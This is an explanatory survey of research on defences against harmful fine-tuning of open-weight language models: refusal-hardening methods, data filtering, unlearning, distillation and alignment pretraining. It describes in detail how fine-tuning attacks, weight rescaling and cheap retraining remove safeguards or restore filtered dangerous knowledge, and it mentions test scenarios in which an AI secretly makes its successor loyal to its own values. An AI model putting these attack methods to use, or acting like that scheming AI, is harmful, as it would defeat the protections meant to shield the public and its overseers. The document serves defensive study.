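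No test can cover methods nobody has thought of, and Casper and colleagues note that researchers haven't yet deliberately attacked defended models with many of the known ones, such as pruning and merging. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete standard, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or activations with less effort. A mathematical guarantee would avoid the need to try every attack, but Rosati and colleagues point out that a guarantee for a family of attacks can't cover more steps than the fastest attack needs.

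Qi and colleagues suggest a more modest approach, modelled on the ratings of burglary-resistant safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with a specified set of common tools for 15 minutes, and the rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts. A comparable rating for a model might be that its harmfulness stayed below 0.3 in 20 repeated runs of LoRA and full fine-tuning, each up to 500 steps long. A buyer could then decide whether 500 steps is enough, and another laboratory could check the claim.

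## Training refusals to withstand later fine-tuning

Ordinary refusal training improves the model that a developer releases but does not account for the effects of later training. Researchers have proposed many ways to make refusals harder to remove, and *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) compares fifteen of them. An attacker wants a model that complies with harmful requests and is still capable, so a defence can try to prevent either the compliance or the capability. Most of the fifteen try to keep the model from becoming harmful, which the paper calls anchoring. The others use self-destruction, in which harmful training also ruins the model's general abilities.

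All fifteen methods build on the usual alignment loss:

A(θ) = S(θ) + G(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights. The developer wants to lower both S(θ), which measures how badly the model predicts refusals of harmful requests, and G(θ), which measures how badly it does on ordinary tasks. The attacker wants to lower a different loss, M(θ), which measures how badly the model predicts answers that comply with harmful requests. The methods differ in how they change or add to A, and Zloczower and colleagues group these changes into four templates.

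### Staying aligned under small disturbances

One template trains the model to remain aligned when something disturbs it slightly. Training minimises

max A(θ + δ) + λG(θ), over all δ in Δ

where δ is a disturbance, Δ is the set of disturbances the developer wants the model to withstand, and λ sets how much extra weight ordinary ability gets. Suppose one set of weights has an alignment loss of 0.01, but a small disturbance can raise it to 2.0. Another set starts at 0.05 and never rises above 0.3. Ordinary training would prefer the first set, but this template prefers the second.

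Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, applied the idea to activations instead of weights. They had noticed that fine-tuning on partly harmful data shifts a model's activations on its alignment examples, and that the shift grows with the share of harmful data. Vaccine therefore teaches the model to refuse while something pushes its activations in the most damaging direction. Each training step runs the examples through the model twice. The first run finds the disturbance for each layer *l*:

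εₗ = ρgₗ / ‖g‖

gₗ is the gradient of the alignment loss with respect to that layer's activations, ‖g‖ is the length of all the layers' gradients taken together, and ρ is the total size of the disturbance. If a model had two layers with gradients of length 0.3 and 0.4, ‖g‖ would be 0.5, and with ρ = 2 the disturbances would have lengths of 1.2 and 1.6. The second run adds these disturbances and updates the weights so that the model still refuses. This roughly doubles the time per training step.

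The gains were modest even in the developers' own tests. They fine-tuned aligned Llama-2-7B models on 1,000 examples, mostly film reviews to classify as positive or negative. When 10% of the examples were harmful, the Vaccine model gave harmful answers 48.2% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 55.2% for a model with ordinary alignment. When 20% were harmful, the figures were 56.6% and 60.0%. The Vaccine model had already given harmful answers 43.8% of the time before this fine-tuning.

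*Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (2025), or VAA, found that a model forgets some refusals much sooner than others. To identify these refusals, its developers fine-tuned an aligned model on Alpaca mixed with 10% harmful data. They called an alignment example vulnerable if the model's response to it changed from safe to harmful at least once. VAA then trains a model on both the vulnerable examples and the rest while disturbing its weights, emphasizing whichever group the model currently handles worse.

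### Removing structure from harmful representations

Another template tries to remove what an attacker would build on:

A(θ) − βM(θ) + αR(θ)

R(θ) measures how much usable structure remains in the model's activations when it processes harmful text, and α and β set the weight of each term. Because of the minus sign, training increases M, which makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers.

*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) explains why raising M isn't enough. A model can become bad at writing harmful text while its activations still contain everything it needs to do so, in which case a little fine-tuning restores the ability. The paper's method, RepNoise, trains the model to make its activations for harmful text match random noise at every layer. If the match were perfect, the activations would contain no information about the text, so the model would have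 nothing from which to build a harmful answer.

The original experiments suggest that the noise term was essential. The researchers trained versions of Llama-2-7B-chat on 10,000 harmful examples at the highest of three learning rates and scored their harmfulness from 0 to 1. The undefended model scored 0.73, a model with M raised but no noise term scored 0.77, and the RepNoise model scored only 0.12. Extra training on 10,000 refusals gave no protection, and that model scored 0.74. Qi and colleagues later found that shuffling the harmful examples and repeating the attack could defeat RepNoise, so the activations probably retained more information than these scores implied.

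### Training against a simulated attacker

A developer can also attack the model during training and penalise the result:

A(θ) + λP(θ′), where θ′ = attack(θ)

Here θ′ is the model's weights after a simulated attack, P(θ′) is a penalty for properties the developer doesn't want those weights to have, and λ sets how strongly the penalty counts. In the Booster method, the attack is a single gradient step on harmful data, and the penalty is the amount by which that step lowers M.

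TAR, the method from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulates much longer attacks. It starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training, and repeats an outer loop:

1. Save the current weights, then fine-tune the model on harmful examples for 64 steps, as an attacker would. This is the inner loop.
2. At intervals along the attack, for example every four steps, compute the gradient of the penalty P at the attacked weights, and average these gradients.
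3. Compute another gradient on harmless data, using a loss that keeps the model's predictions accurate and its activations close to their original values.
4. Return to the saved weights and apply both gradients to them.

The update in the last step is

θ ← θ − η(λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂)

where g₁ is the average gradient from the attack, g₂ is the gradient from the harmless data, λ₁ and λ₂ are their weights, and η is the step size. For refusals, the researchers ran the outer loop 100 times, which meant 6,400 steps of simulated attack.

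The developer can change only the starting weights, but g₁ describes how to improve the attacked ones. Calculating exactly how the starting weights affect the result of 64 training steps would take far too much computation, so TAR assumes that shifting the starting weights shifts the final weights by the same amount. Suppose a model has one weight, and an attack moves it from 1.0 to 0.4. If raising the weight from 0.4 would reduce the penalty, TAR raises the starting weight, perhaps to 1.02. If the assumption holds, the next attack will end near 0.42.

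The choice of penalty matters a great deal. When the researchers tried to keep a model from relearning dangerous knowledge by making the attacker's loss as high as possible, the loss rose sharply at the start of the simulated attack and then quickly fell. The loss stayed high throughout when they instead rewarded the attacked model for being as uncertain as possible about the next token. For refusals, they used the DPO loss, which rewards the attacked model for still preferring a refusal to a harmful answer.

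TAR made refusals only slightly more durable. After five kinds of fine-tuning attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time on average with TAR and 72.5% without it. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10 before any attack.

The results for dangerous knowledge were much better in the developers' tests. When the researchers lengthened the inner loop from 8 steps to as many as 64, the model withstood longer attacks. They also found an attack that defeated an early version by training the model on harmless text before biology. It raised accuracy on questions about hazardous biology to 58.7%, compared with 25% for guessing. After they added a 64-step version of this attack to the simulations, accuracy reached only 29.7% under 500-step attacks of the same kind. TAR can therefore withstand attacks longer than those simulated in training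 and fix a known weakness, but the developer may have to discover that weakness first.

### Making harmful training damage the model

The remaining template accepts that an attacker may succeed in making the model harmful and tries to make the result useless:

A(θ) + K(θ)

K(θ) is low when training that lowers M also raises G, so that learning to give harmful answers damages general ability. SEAM, from Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, uses

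K(θ) = β cos(g₁, g₂)

where g₁ is the gradient of the loss on harmful answers, g₂ is the gradient on harmless ones, and β sets the weight of the term. The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A small attack step changes the weights by −ηg₁, which changes the loss on harmless text by about −η(g₁ · g₂). Suppose both gradients have length 2, their cosine is −0.5 and η is 0.01. The product g₁ · g₂ is then −2, so each attack step raises the harmless loss by 0.02. If nothing else changed, 100 steps would raise it by 2, making the average correct token about a seventh as likely.

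SEAM also trains the model to refuse and raises M directly. With a higher M, an attacker needs more steps, and each step does more damage. The cosine term seems to cause the collapse, because attacks hardly affected general ability when the researchers left that term out.

In tests on Llama-2-7B, the strongest attack cut the SEAM model's average score on four general tests from about 51% to below 30%, which is close to random guessing on some of them. Milder attacks left the model capable but mostly safe. An attacker might try to prevent the collapse by mixing harmful examples with harmless ones. When 20% of the mixture was harmful, the SEAM model kept its general ability and scored only 9.5 out of 100 for harmfulness, compared with 76.6 for the undefended model.

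SEAM did less well against kinds of harm it had not been trained on. The researchers counted a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeded 10 while its general score stayed above 30%, and none of their main attacks compromised SEAM. But in another experiment, they trained the defence on seven categories of harm and attacked with seven others. The mildest attack raised harmfulness to 11.7 and left the general score at 49.7%, which narrowly meets their definition of compromise. The defence still helped, since the undefended model reached 27.1 under the same attack. The researchers leave open whether SEAM would withstand attacks designed to preserve the model's abilities.

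Self-destruction could also hurt innocent users whose data happens to include something harmful. SEAM's mixed-data results are encouraging on this point. TAR may carry the same risk, although its main aim is anchoring. Its developers found that when the model withstood an attack on dangerous knowledge, it also lost much of its general ability. They warn that ordinary users would have to keep such material out of their data.

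### What happens when the attacker keeps training

Each template protects the model from an attacker whose limits the developer chose in advance. The disturbances have a maximum size, the simulated attack has a fixed number of steps, and the noise and opposing gradients exist in the released weights but may not last as those weights change. Zloczower and colleagues expected these protections to wear off under longer training, so they ran an ordinary attack for longer.

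They tested six defences on Llama-2-7B-chat, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B-β. Vaccine, VAA and SAM-unlearning use disturbances. Booster and CTRAP simulate attacks, although CTRAP uses its simulation to build in self-destruction. SDD links harmful learning to a loss of ability. It trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but unrelated text, so that undoing this training should damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

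The attack fine-tuned each model with LoRA on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes through the data, or 3,375 steps. The researchers ran it at three learning rates on every combination of model and defence, which made 72 runs, and on the four undefended models. At 21 points in each run, they measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT on 1,000 new requests, and capability with 600 multiple-choice questions from four general tests.

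All 72 defended models were more harmful after fine-tuning than at release. Their harmfulness scores rose by 0.372 on average, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model, so the defences gave almost no protection against an attacker who completed the run.

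A defence can allow a small rise in harmfulness and still be useful, so the count of 72 out of 72 is less informative than it sounds. Better tests are how the defended models compare with undefended ones and whether the attacked model remained capable. The table gives four results at the highest learning rate.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness at the end | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
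|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA, Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine succeeded completely, since the model became harmful and its capability even rose. CTRAP's result is more ambiguous because its model lost about 13% of its capability, more than the 10% that Hossain and colleagues allow in TamperBench but far less than the collapse CTRAP was supposed to cause. The attack on VAA's Qwen3 model raised harmfulness to a peak of 0.363, but by the end the model was close to guessing on the general tests and would have been of little use.

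VAA on Zephyr is the exception, with harmfulness staying at or below 0.069 at all three learning rates. But the defence reduced the model's capability from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack, a loss of more than a third. Few developers would release a model that had lost that much capability. VAA also did not keep harmfulness this low on the other three models.

The study used one random seed per run and one dataset, so an individual result could be partly luck. The researchers chose the settings for four of the defences using the same 600 questions they used to measure capability, which makes the capability figures less independent than they look. They also had to adapt SAM-unlearning to refusals, because it was originally a method for removing knowledge of biology. They did not test RepNoise, TAR or SEAM, so the results are not direct evidence about those methods. The attacks lasted only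 three epochs, and VAA's protection on Zephyr might fail in a longer one.

Some of these defences were also tested outside their intended conditions. Vaccine's developers designed it for companies that fine-tune models for customers, where only a small part of the data might be harmful. The 72 runs show that a developer shouldn't rely on Vaccine for a model that anyone can download and train on nothing but harmful examples, but they don't show that it fails in the setting it was designed for. The attack was fairly simple and didn't target the weaknesses of any particular defence, so a skilled attacker could probably do better.

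### TamperBench's results for defended models

TamperBench searches for the most damaging attack settings within 1,024 steps, so it tests a more adaptable attacker over a shorter run. Hossain and colleagues included five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct published by the defences' developers. TAR was the most durable, reducing the worst harmfulness score from 0.88 to 0.76. After malicious attacks, the TAR model still refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model.

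TAR severely weakened the model even before any attack. The TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model and 0.10 for guessing. Part of the drop came from formatting, because in 22% of cases the model didn't give the letter of an option as instructed. But when another model graded the answers by their content, the score rose only to 0.24, so most of the loss was real. The defense also left an attacker with less capability to preserve. The 10% rule applies to each model's own starting score, so a version of the TAR model that scored about 0.16 would have passed.

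A defence called CRL, which groups the activations for harmful prompts closely together, kept the model's MMLU-Pro score at about 0.45. It reduced average harmfulness after benign fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. After malicious fine-tuning, models with and without CRL both averaged 0.85, so CRL may be worth using only against accidental damage.

Hossain and colleagues also themselves applied seven defences to each of three models with about 8 billion weights. Against the full set of malicious attacks, four of the defences left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. The remaining two defences, including a variant of Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, yet average harmfulness after the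 attacks was still at least 0.70. The experiments used the original papers' settings, and different settings might have done less damage.

The defences worked better against a weaker attack. The researchers limited the attack to 64 steps with 2% harmful data and searched for the defence settings that resisted it best. Booster lowered harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. A version of TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Under a full-strength LoRA attack, however, harmfulness reached at least 0.82 on all of these defended models.

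A fine-tuning service could plausibly hold its customers to something like the weaker attack, but a developer that releases the weights can't.

### Who moves last, and whether delay is worth having

Zloczower and colleagues argue that a developer can't guarantee protection against longer attacks by simulating more steps, say 640 instead of 64. The developer has to commit to a defence before release, so an attacker can then choose to train for longer than the developer prepared for.

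Lengthening an attack also takes less compute than training a model to resist the longer attack. TAR's developers had to simulate an attack in every round of training, so making each of the 100 simulations 64 steps longer would add 6,400 steps, while an attacker has to lengthen only one run. Drawing on research on attacks against image classifiers and other models, Zloczower and colleagues argue that few realistic attackers can run 100 steps but not 1,000.

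This argument shows that a defence can't rely on the attacker stopping early, but it doesn't prove that every defence must fail against an attacker with limited resources. The VAA models show that a model can leave the region its developer protected without becoming both harmful and capable. No defence can withstand unlimited training, because an attacker with enough computing power could train a new model from scratch. TAR's developers exclude such attackers for that reason. But pretraining takes vastly more computing power than a few thousand steps of fine-tuning, and a defence that held across most of that range would be very valuable even if it eventually failed.

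Many researchers in this field claim only that their defences make harmful fine-tuning harder. Rosati and colleagues define a viable defence as one that makes an attack take more training steps than the attacker has the resources to run. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Henderson and colleagues, who proposed self-destructing models in 2023, as arguing similarly that defences built into the weights should make a model harder to adapt to harmful tasks. TAR's developers also expect attackers to get around it eventually and recommend using it only alongside other protections.

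Making an attack more expensive could discourage casual misuse, and delaying it by weeks could give others time to prepare for what a new model can do. But current defences seem to add far too little cost. At the estimated 2 cents a step for a fairly small model, another 1,000 steps would cost an attacker $20. The protection also lasts only until somebody shares a successfully altered model, because everyone else can then download it without repeating the attack.

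In most of the 72 runs, harmfulness began to rise within the first epoch, after about the same amount of training as in the undefended models, which suggests that the delay was often short. The study doesn't establish exactly how short, because each learning rate started near zero and rose gradually on a schedule designed for the full three epochs. An attacker who planned a brief run could have made the model harmful sooner. Measuring the delay would take separate attacks of, say, 50, 100, 200 and 400 steps, each with its own best settings. A developer could then compare the extra training an attacker needs with the ability that the defence takes away from every legitimate user.

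## Removing the knowledge instead of the willingness

Training on ten examples can make a model willing to answer harmful requests, but it can't teach the model a subject it never learned. To keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, a developer can leave the material out of pretraining (data filtering) or train a finished model to remove that knowledge (unlearning). Both methods can produce a model that answers dangerous questions badly at release, but they differ in how much training it takes to restore the knowledge.

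### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-weight models, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on all the text and the others on a version without documents related to biological threats. As a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they used facts that a weapons programme might draw on but that are fairly harmless in themselves.

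Their filter had two stages. First, another language model listed key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on these subjects, and a program searched the training data for those terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of them and needed no further check. A small classifier then checked the rest. The researchers had trained it on 198,184 labelled documents to separate threat-related biology from ordinary biology and other text, so that harmless documents that mentioned pathogens could stay. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used to train a model.

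The strong filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document with at least two of the terms, which removed 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of midtraining documents. The weak filter used the classifier in midtraining and removed only 5.0% of documents there.

Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right on WMDP-Bio, a widely used test with four options per question, compared with 25% for guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder test that scored each possible answer separately, so that a model couldn't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test, and they showed no loss in unrelated abilities.

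At this point, filtering had no clear advantage over circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a finished model's activations for harmful text. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions. Filtering's advantage appeared when the researchers trained the models on another 305 million tokens of threat-related scientific text, using either full fine-tuning or LoRA. They report that the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as the defences applied after pretraining withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

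O'Brien and colleagues tested how well filtered models can use information in their prompts, using 1,000 questions that a language model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered and unfiltered models both answered well. Models with circuit breaking had trouble using the abstract, so filtering and circuit breaking complement each other. But no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the text. The researchers note that anyone who can find the right paper could also read it without a model, which limits how much this weakness adds to the danger.

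The researchers also tried adding false documents about biological threats to midtraining, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. This had no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even false biology helped them guess better.

Filtering also works on dangerous subjects beyond biology, although it can leave much of the knowledge in place. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data of models at Anthropic. The models' scores on a test of harmful capabilities fell about a third of the way to the level of random guessing, and the models kept their useful capabilities.

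### Does unlearning remove facts or hide them?

Filtering requires a developer to decide what to leave out before an expensive training run. Unlearning is much cheaper because it starts from a finished model. *K-Bench* (2026) distinguishes methods that change the weights from methods that instead intervene while the model runs, for example by editing its activations. Someone who has downloaded the model can simply run it without the intervention, so only changes to the weights could protect an open-weight model.

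If a model can no longer state a fact after unlearning, the fact may have been removed or only made harder to reach. Retraining the model on that fact can't show which, because the retraining might teach it again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by using facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of different events in the 20th century. They made a model unlearn all the facts, retrained it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. If the model then gets the remaining dates right, they must still have been in its weights, because the retraining couldn't have taught them.

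The researchers applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B. One raised the model's loss on the facts, one disrupted its activations, and one trained it on wrong answers. Besides the dates, they used general exam questions and questions about hazardous knowledge, with 628 questions in each retraining set and 157 in each test set. In every case, the unlearned model recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining.

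That percentage slightly overstates the recovery because it counts lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scores 80% and the unlearned model scores 70.4% after retraining, a recovery of 88%. If guessing would score 25%, the unlearned model has regained about 83% of the original's advantage over guessing. Most of the knowledge was still there by either measure. Retraining still brought back much of what the model knew about the dates after stronger unlearning, which disrupted the activations so heavily that accuracy on other subjects fell to 25%.

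Facts that a model had learned by fine-tuning were easier to remove. Deeb and Roger taught the model random birthdays for invented people and then made it unlearn them. For two of the three methods, recovery was below 35%. Researchers who test unlearning on invented facts may therefore overestimate how well it works on knowledge from pretraining, although this result comes from only one dataset.

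Low recovery would not have proved that the facts were gone. If a method hid each fact in a different way, retraining on some of them might not uncover the others.

### Copying the behaviour into a new network

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, asked what would happen if unlearning looked perfect judging by a model's outputs. They trained a small model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and another, the "oracle", on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's predictions in both languages, until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable.

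When the researchers then trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. Its outputs had matched those of a model that had never seen Korean, so the difference must have come from traces of Korean left in its weights.

The researchers also trained a new network, starting from random weights, to reproduce the oracle's predictions, a method called distillation. The new network learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. Distillation passes on a model's behavior without copying its weights, which may contain hidden knowledge.

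A developer who hasn't filtered the data has no model trained on filtered data to copy, so Lee and colleagues used an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher. They made models unlearn Korean, or multiplication and division, and distilled each one into a new network. These networks relearned the lost ability much more slowly than the unlearned models, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The teacher's quality also mattered. One unlearning method left its teacher with only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, which it was supposed to keep, and 6.8% on multiplication and division. The network distilled from it was less resistant to relearning than one whose teacher scored 80% and 1.3% on the same tasks.

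Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. They called this method UNDO. The damaged weights are

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

Here θ stands for the unlearned model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the size of the noise, and α sets how much of the original to discard. With α = 0.6, the model keeps 40% of each weight. More damage slowed relearning but made the repair take longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It took 60% to 80% as much computation as that training, and the developer had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data. This computation is in addition to what was used to train the original model.

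The gains were less clear in a more realistic test. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version of UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an ordinary pretrained model, to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. The model relearned more slowly than after unlearning alone, but its average MMLU score fell by 4.88%, and other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. The researchers suspect that the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

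### Why missing information can't guarantee slow relearning

Filtering and distillation seem to work because they leave less in the weights for an attacker to recover. But in October 2026, Rosati and colleagues proved that the absence of information about a subject cannot by itself guarantee that a model will take a long time to learn it.

They measured information as mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing tells you nothing about another. For filtering, they measured it between the model's weights and the excluded documents, and for unlearning, between the model's activations and the right answers.

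A model with just two weights, *a* and *b*, shows the problem. Let its output be w = ab, and let the dangerous skill be to output 1, so that the loss is ½(ab − 1)². If *a* is 0, the output is 0 whatever *b* is, and it reveals nothing about the skill. With a step size of 0.01, one gradient step changes the weights as follows:

a ← a − 0.01(ab − 1)b

b ← b − 0.01(ab − 1)a

If the model starts with a = 0 and b = 10, *a* rises to 0.1 and *b* stays at 10. The output is now 1, so the model has fully learned the skill in one step. If it starts with a = 0 and b = 1, *a* rises only to 0.01, and so does the output. At that step size, the output takes about 150 steps to reach 0.9.

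Both models start with an output of 0, so any guarantee based only on the output has to cover both and can't exceed one step. A competent attacker could also teach the slower model the skill in one step, either by raising the step size to 1 or by first multiplying *b* by 10 and dividing *a* by 10, which doesn't change the output.

In the experiment described earlier, Rosati and colleagues rescaled language models from *Deep Ignorance* in a similar way. The table gives the models' accuracy, in per cent, after 293 steps of training on questions about hazardous biology.

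| Model | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues reported is "simply" an artifact of how the weights were written. The table doesn't quite support this. The rescaled filtered model caught up with the unfiltered model on the questions it had trained on, which it could have memorised, but remained 6 points behind on new ones. That gap is uncertain because each figure averages only three runs. Some of the accuracy on new questions may also come from learning to pick the longest answer rather than learning biology. Training for 293 steps on test questions is also a very different attack from training for 10,000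 steps on scientific papers.

Still, an attacker can rescale a model with almost no effort, so a fair test of filtering should compare the fastest versions of both models. The proof limits only what a developer can guarantee, and Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that filtering and unlearning may slow attacks in practice.

### Cheap recovery in protein models

Another study from October 2026, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, found that filtering can fail against a much simpler attack. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, the way a chatbot learns from text. Biologists use these models to predict, for instance, how a mutation will affect a protein. These models could also help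 someone design a dangerous virus, and most are open-weight.

The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering out viral proteins made the models worse at predictions about them, especially the larger models. One test compared the models' rankings of mutations with laboratory measurements, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. For viral proteins, the largest model scored 0.196 higher than the smallest without filtering, but only 0.071 higher with it. For other proteins, the difference was about 0.23 in both cases.

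The loss varied widely between viruses, however. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for most of the average loss, while predictions for influenza's family barely changed.

Fine-tuning on the excluded proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance, using at most 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a per cent of the amount used in pretraining. At $4 an hour for a suitable processor, restoring the ability to predict viral sequences cost about $15 for a model with 650 million weights and between $47 and $79 for the largest model. The paper concludes that filtering is moderately effective but "not durable" against someone with modest resources and the relevant data.

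Even harmless data restored some of the ability. Training the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements for non-viral proteins raised its score on viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214. That closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model, which also improved with the same training and stayed ahead.

These results are compatible with the finding that filtering resists ten times as much training as other defences, because the other defences resist so little that ten times as much is still a small amount. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the 10,000-step attacks in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in computing. In a University of Oxford (2025) announcement of that study, Casper said that a filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That now looks too strong. *Deep Ignorance* was more careful, and acknowledged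 that 10,000 steps is not a very large amount.

O'Brien and colleagues expected the data to be the greater obstacle, and the protein results support this. Protein sequences are mostly public, so Maiwald and colleagues did not include the cost of collecting them in their estimate. By contrast, creating the WMDP tests and their training documents cost more than $200,000, and dangerous instructions should be harder to obtain than these fairly harmless substitutes. Filtering is therefore likely to last longest when the excluded knowledge is hard to find elsewhere. Maiwald and colleagues also found that removing some virus families barely affected predictions for the others. A model may therefore be unable to make up for missing data on one family by using data on its relatives, so restricting access to the most dangerous data looks worthwhile.

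The protein study trained each model only once, and it measured predictions, not the ability to cause harm. But there is also evidence of trouble with Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data, but Scale AI and several partners reported that harmful knowledge may persist in the model's hidden layers and that common techniques can recover it.

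### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot applied a similar idea to a far larger model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training so that the open release would not extend what freely available AI could do. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%.

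The cuts roughly doubled the share of tasks the model failed, but they left most of its ability intact. The released model still did much better than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%. Attacking software draws on the same skills as writing and repairing it, so a model that becomes a better programmer probably becomes a better hacker even without training on hacking. K3.1 Pro was also built by further training K3, which may already have learned some of what Moonshot later left out.

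Nobody seems to have published a test of how long the reduction lasts. Moonshot could easily run one because it has both versions of the model. It could train each on the same hacking material and count the steps until the released version catches up with the other. If ordinary programming data had the same effect, the cuts would offer little protection even against users who meant no harm.

### Why filtering doesn't produce honesty

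Filtering out toxic or otherwise harmful text has worked much less well than filtering out technical knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, of models pretrained on data with such text removed. After safety training, these models were sometimes easier to manipulate with certain prompts than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned some of Maini's models to undo their safety training, and the filtered models were not consistently harder to corrupt than the unfiltered ones.

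The earlier studies suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to a model's tendencies but not to its technical knowledge. The steps for making a weapon are precise and appear in few documents, so a developer can remove them, and an attacker has to put every missing step back. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge, so a few examples are enough to teach the tendency again.

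This explanation is still a hypothesis, but it would apply even more strongly to honesty. To lie, a model only needs to know what is true and what somebody might believe instead. It needs the same knowledge to correct a student's mistake, write a detective story or recognise a fraud, so no developer could remove it and keep a useful model. Good intent concerns how a model uses what it knows. To influence that through pretraining, developers will have to consider what to add to the data as well as what to leave out. They could, for instance, add documents about AI systems that behave well.

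## Teaching values during pretraining and midtraining

Refusal training comes late and uses little data, which may be part of why it is so easy to undo. If so, values that a model learns earlier, from much more data, might last longer. Elasticity is another reason to teach values early, because a model that drifted back towards its pretraining behaviour would do less harm if pretraining had taught it to behave well.

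Alignment pretraining mixes documents about how AI systems behave into the pretraining data. Alignment midtraining adds them only during midtraining. The documents are ordinary prose, such as news articles and stories.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

Pretraining data contains a lot of text about dangerous AI, from science fiction to research on deception. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model told to act as an AI assistant will draw on those descriptions and behave accordingly, which the researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each. One model received ordinary text, and another received the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two received the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about an AI facing a high-stakes choice. The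 AI behaved well in the documents given to one model and badly in those given to the other.

The models then answered 4,174 two-option questions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices before any post-training. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the first set of questions but not those in the second set, which came from a textbook.

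| Pretraining data | Scenarios in the documents | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 | 40 |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Ordinary text plus misaligned AI | 51 | 40 |
| Ordinary text plus aligned AI | 9 | 6 |

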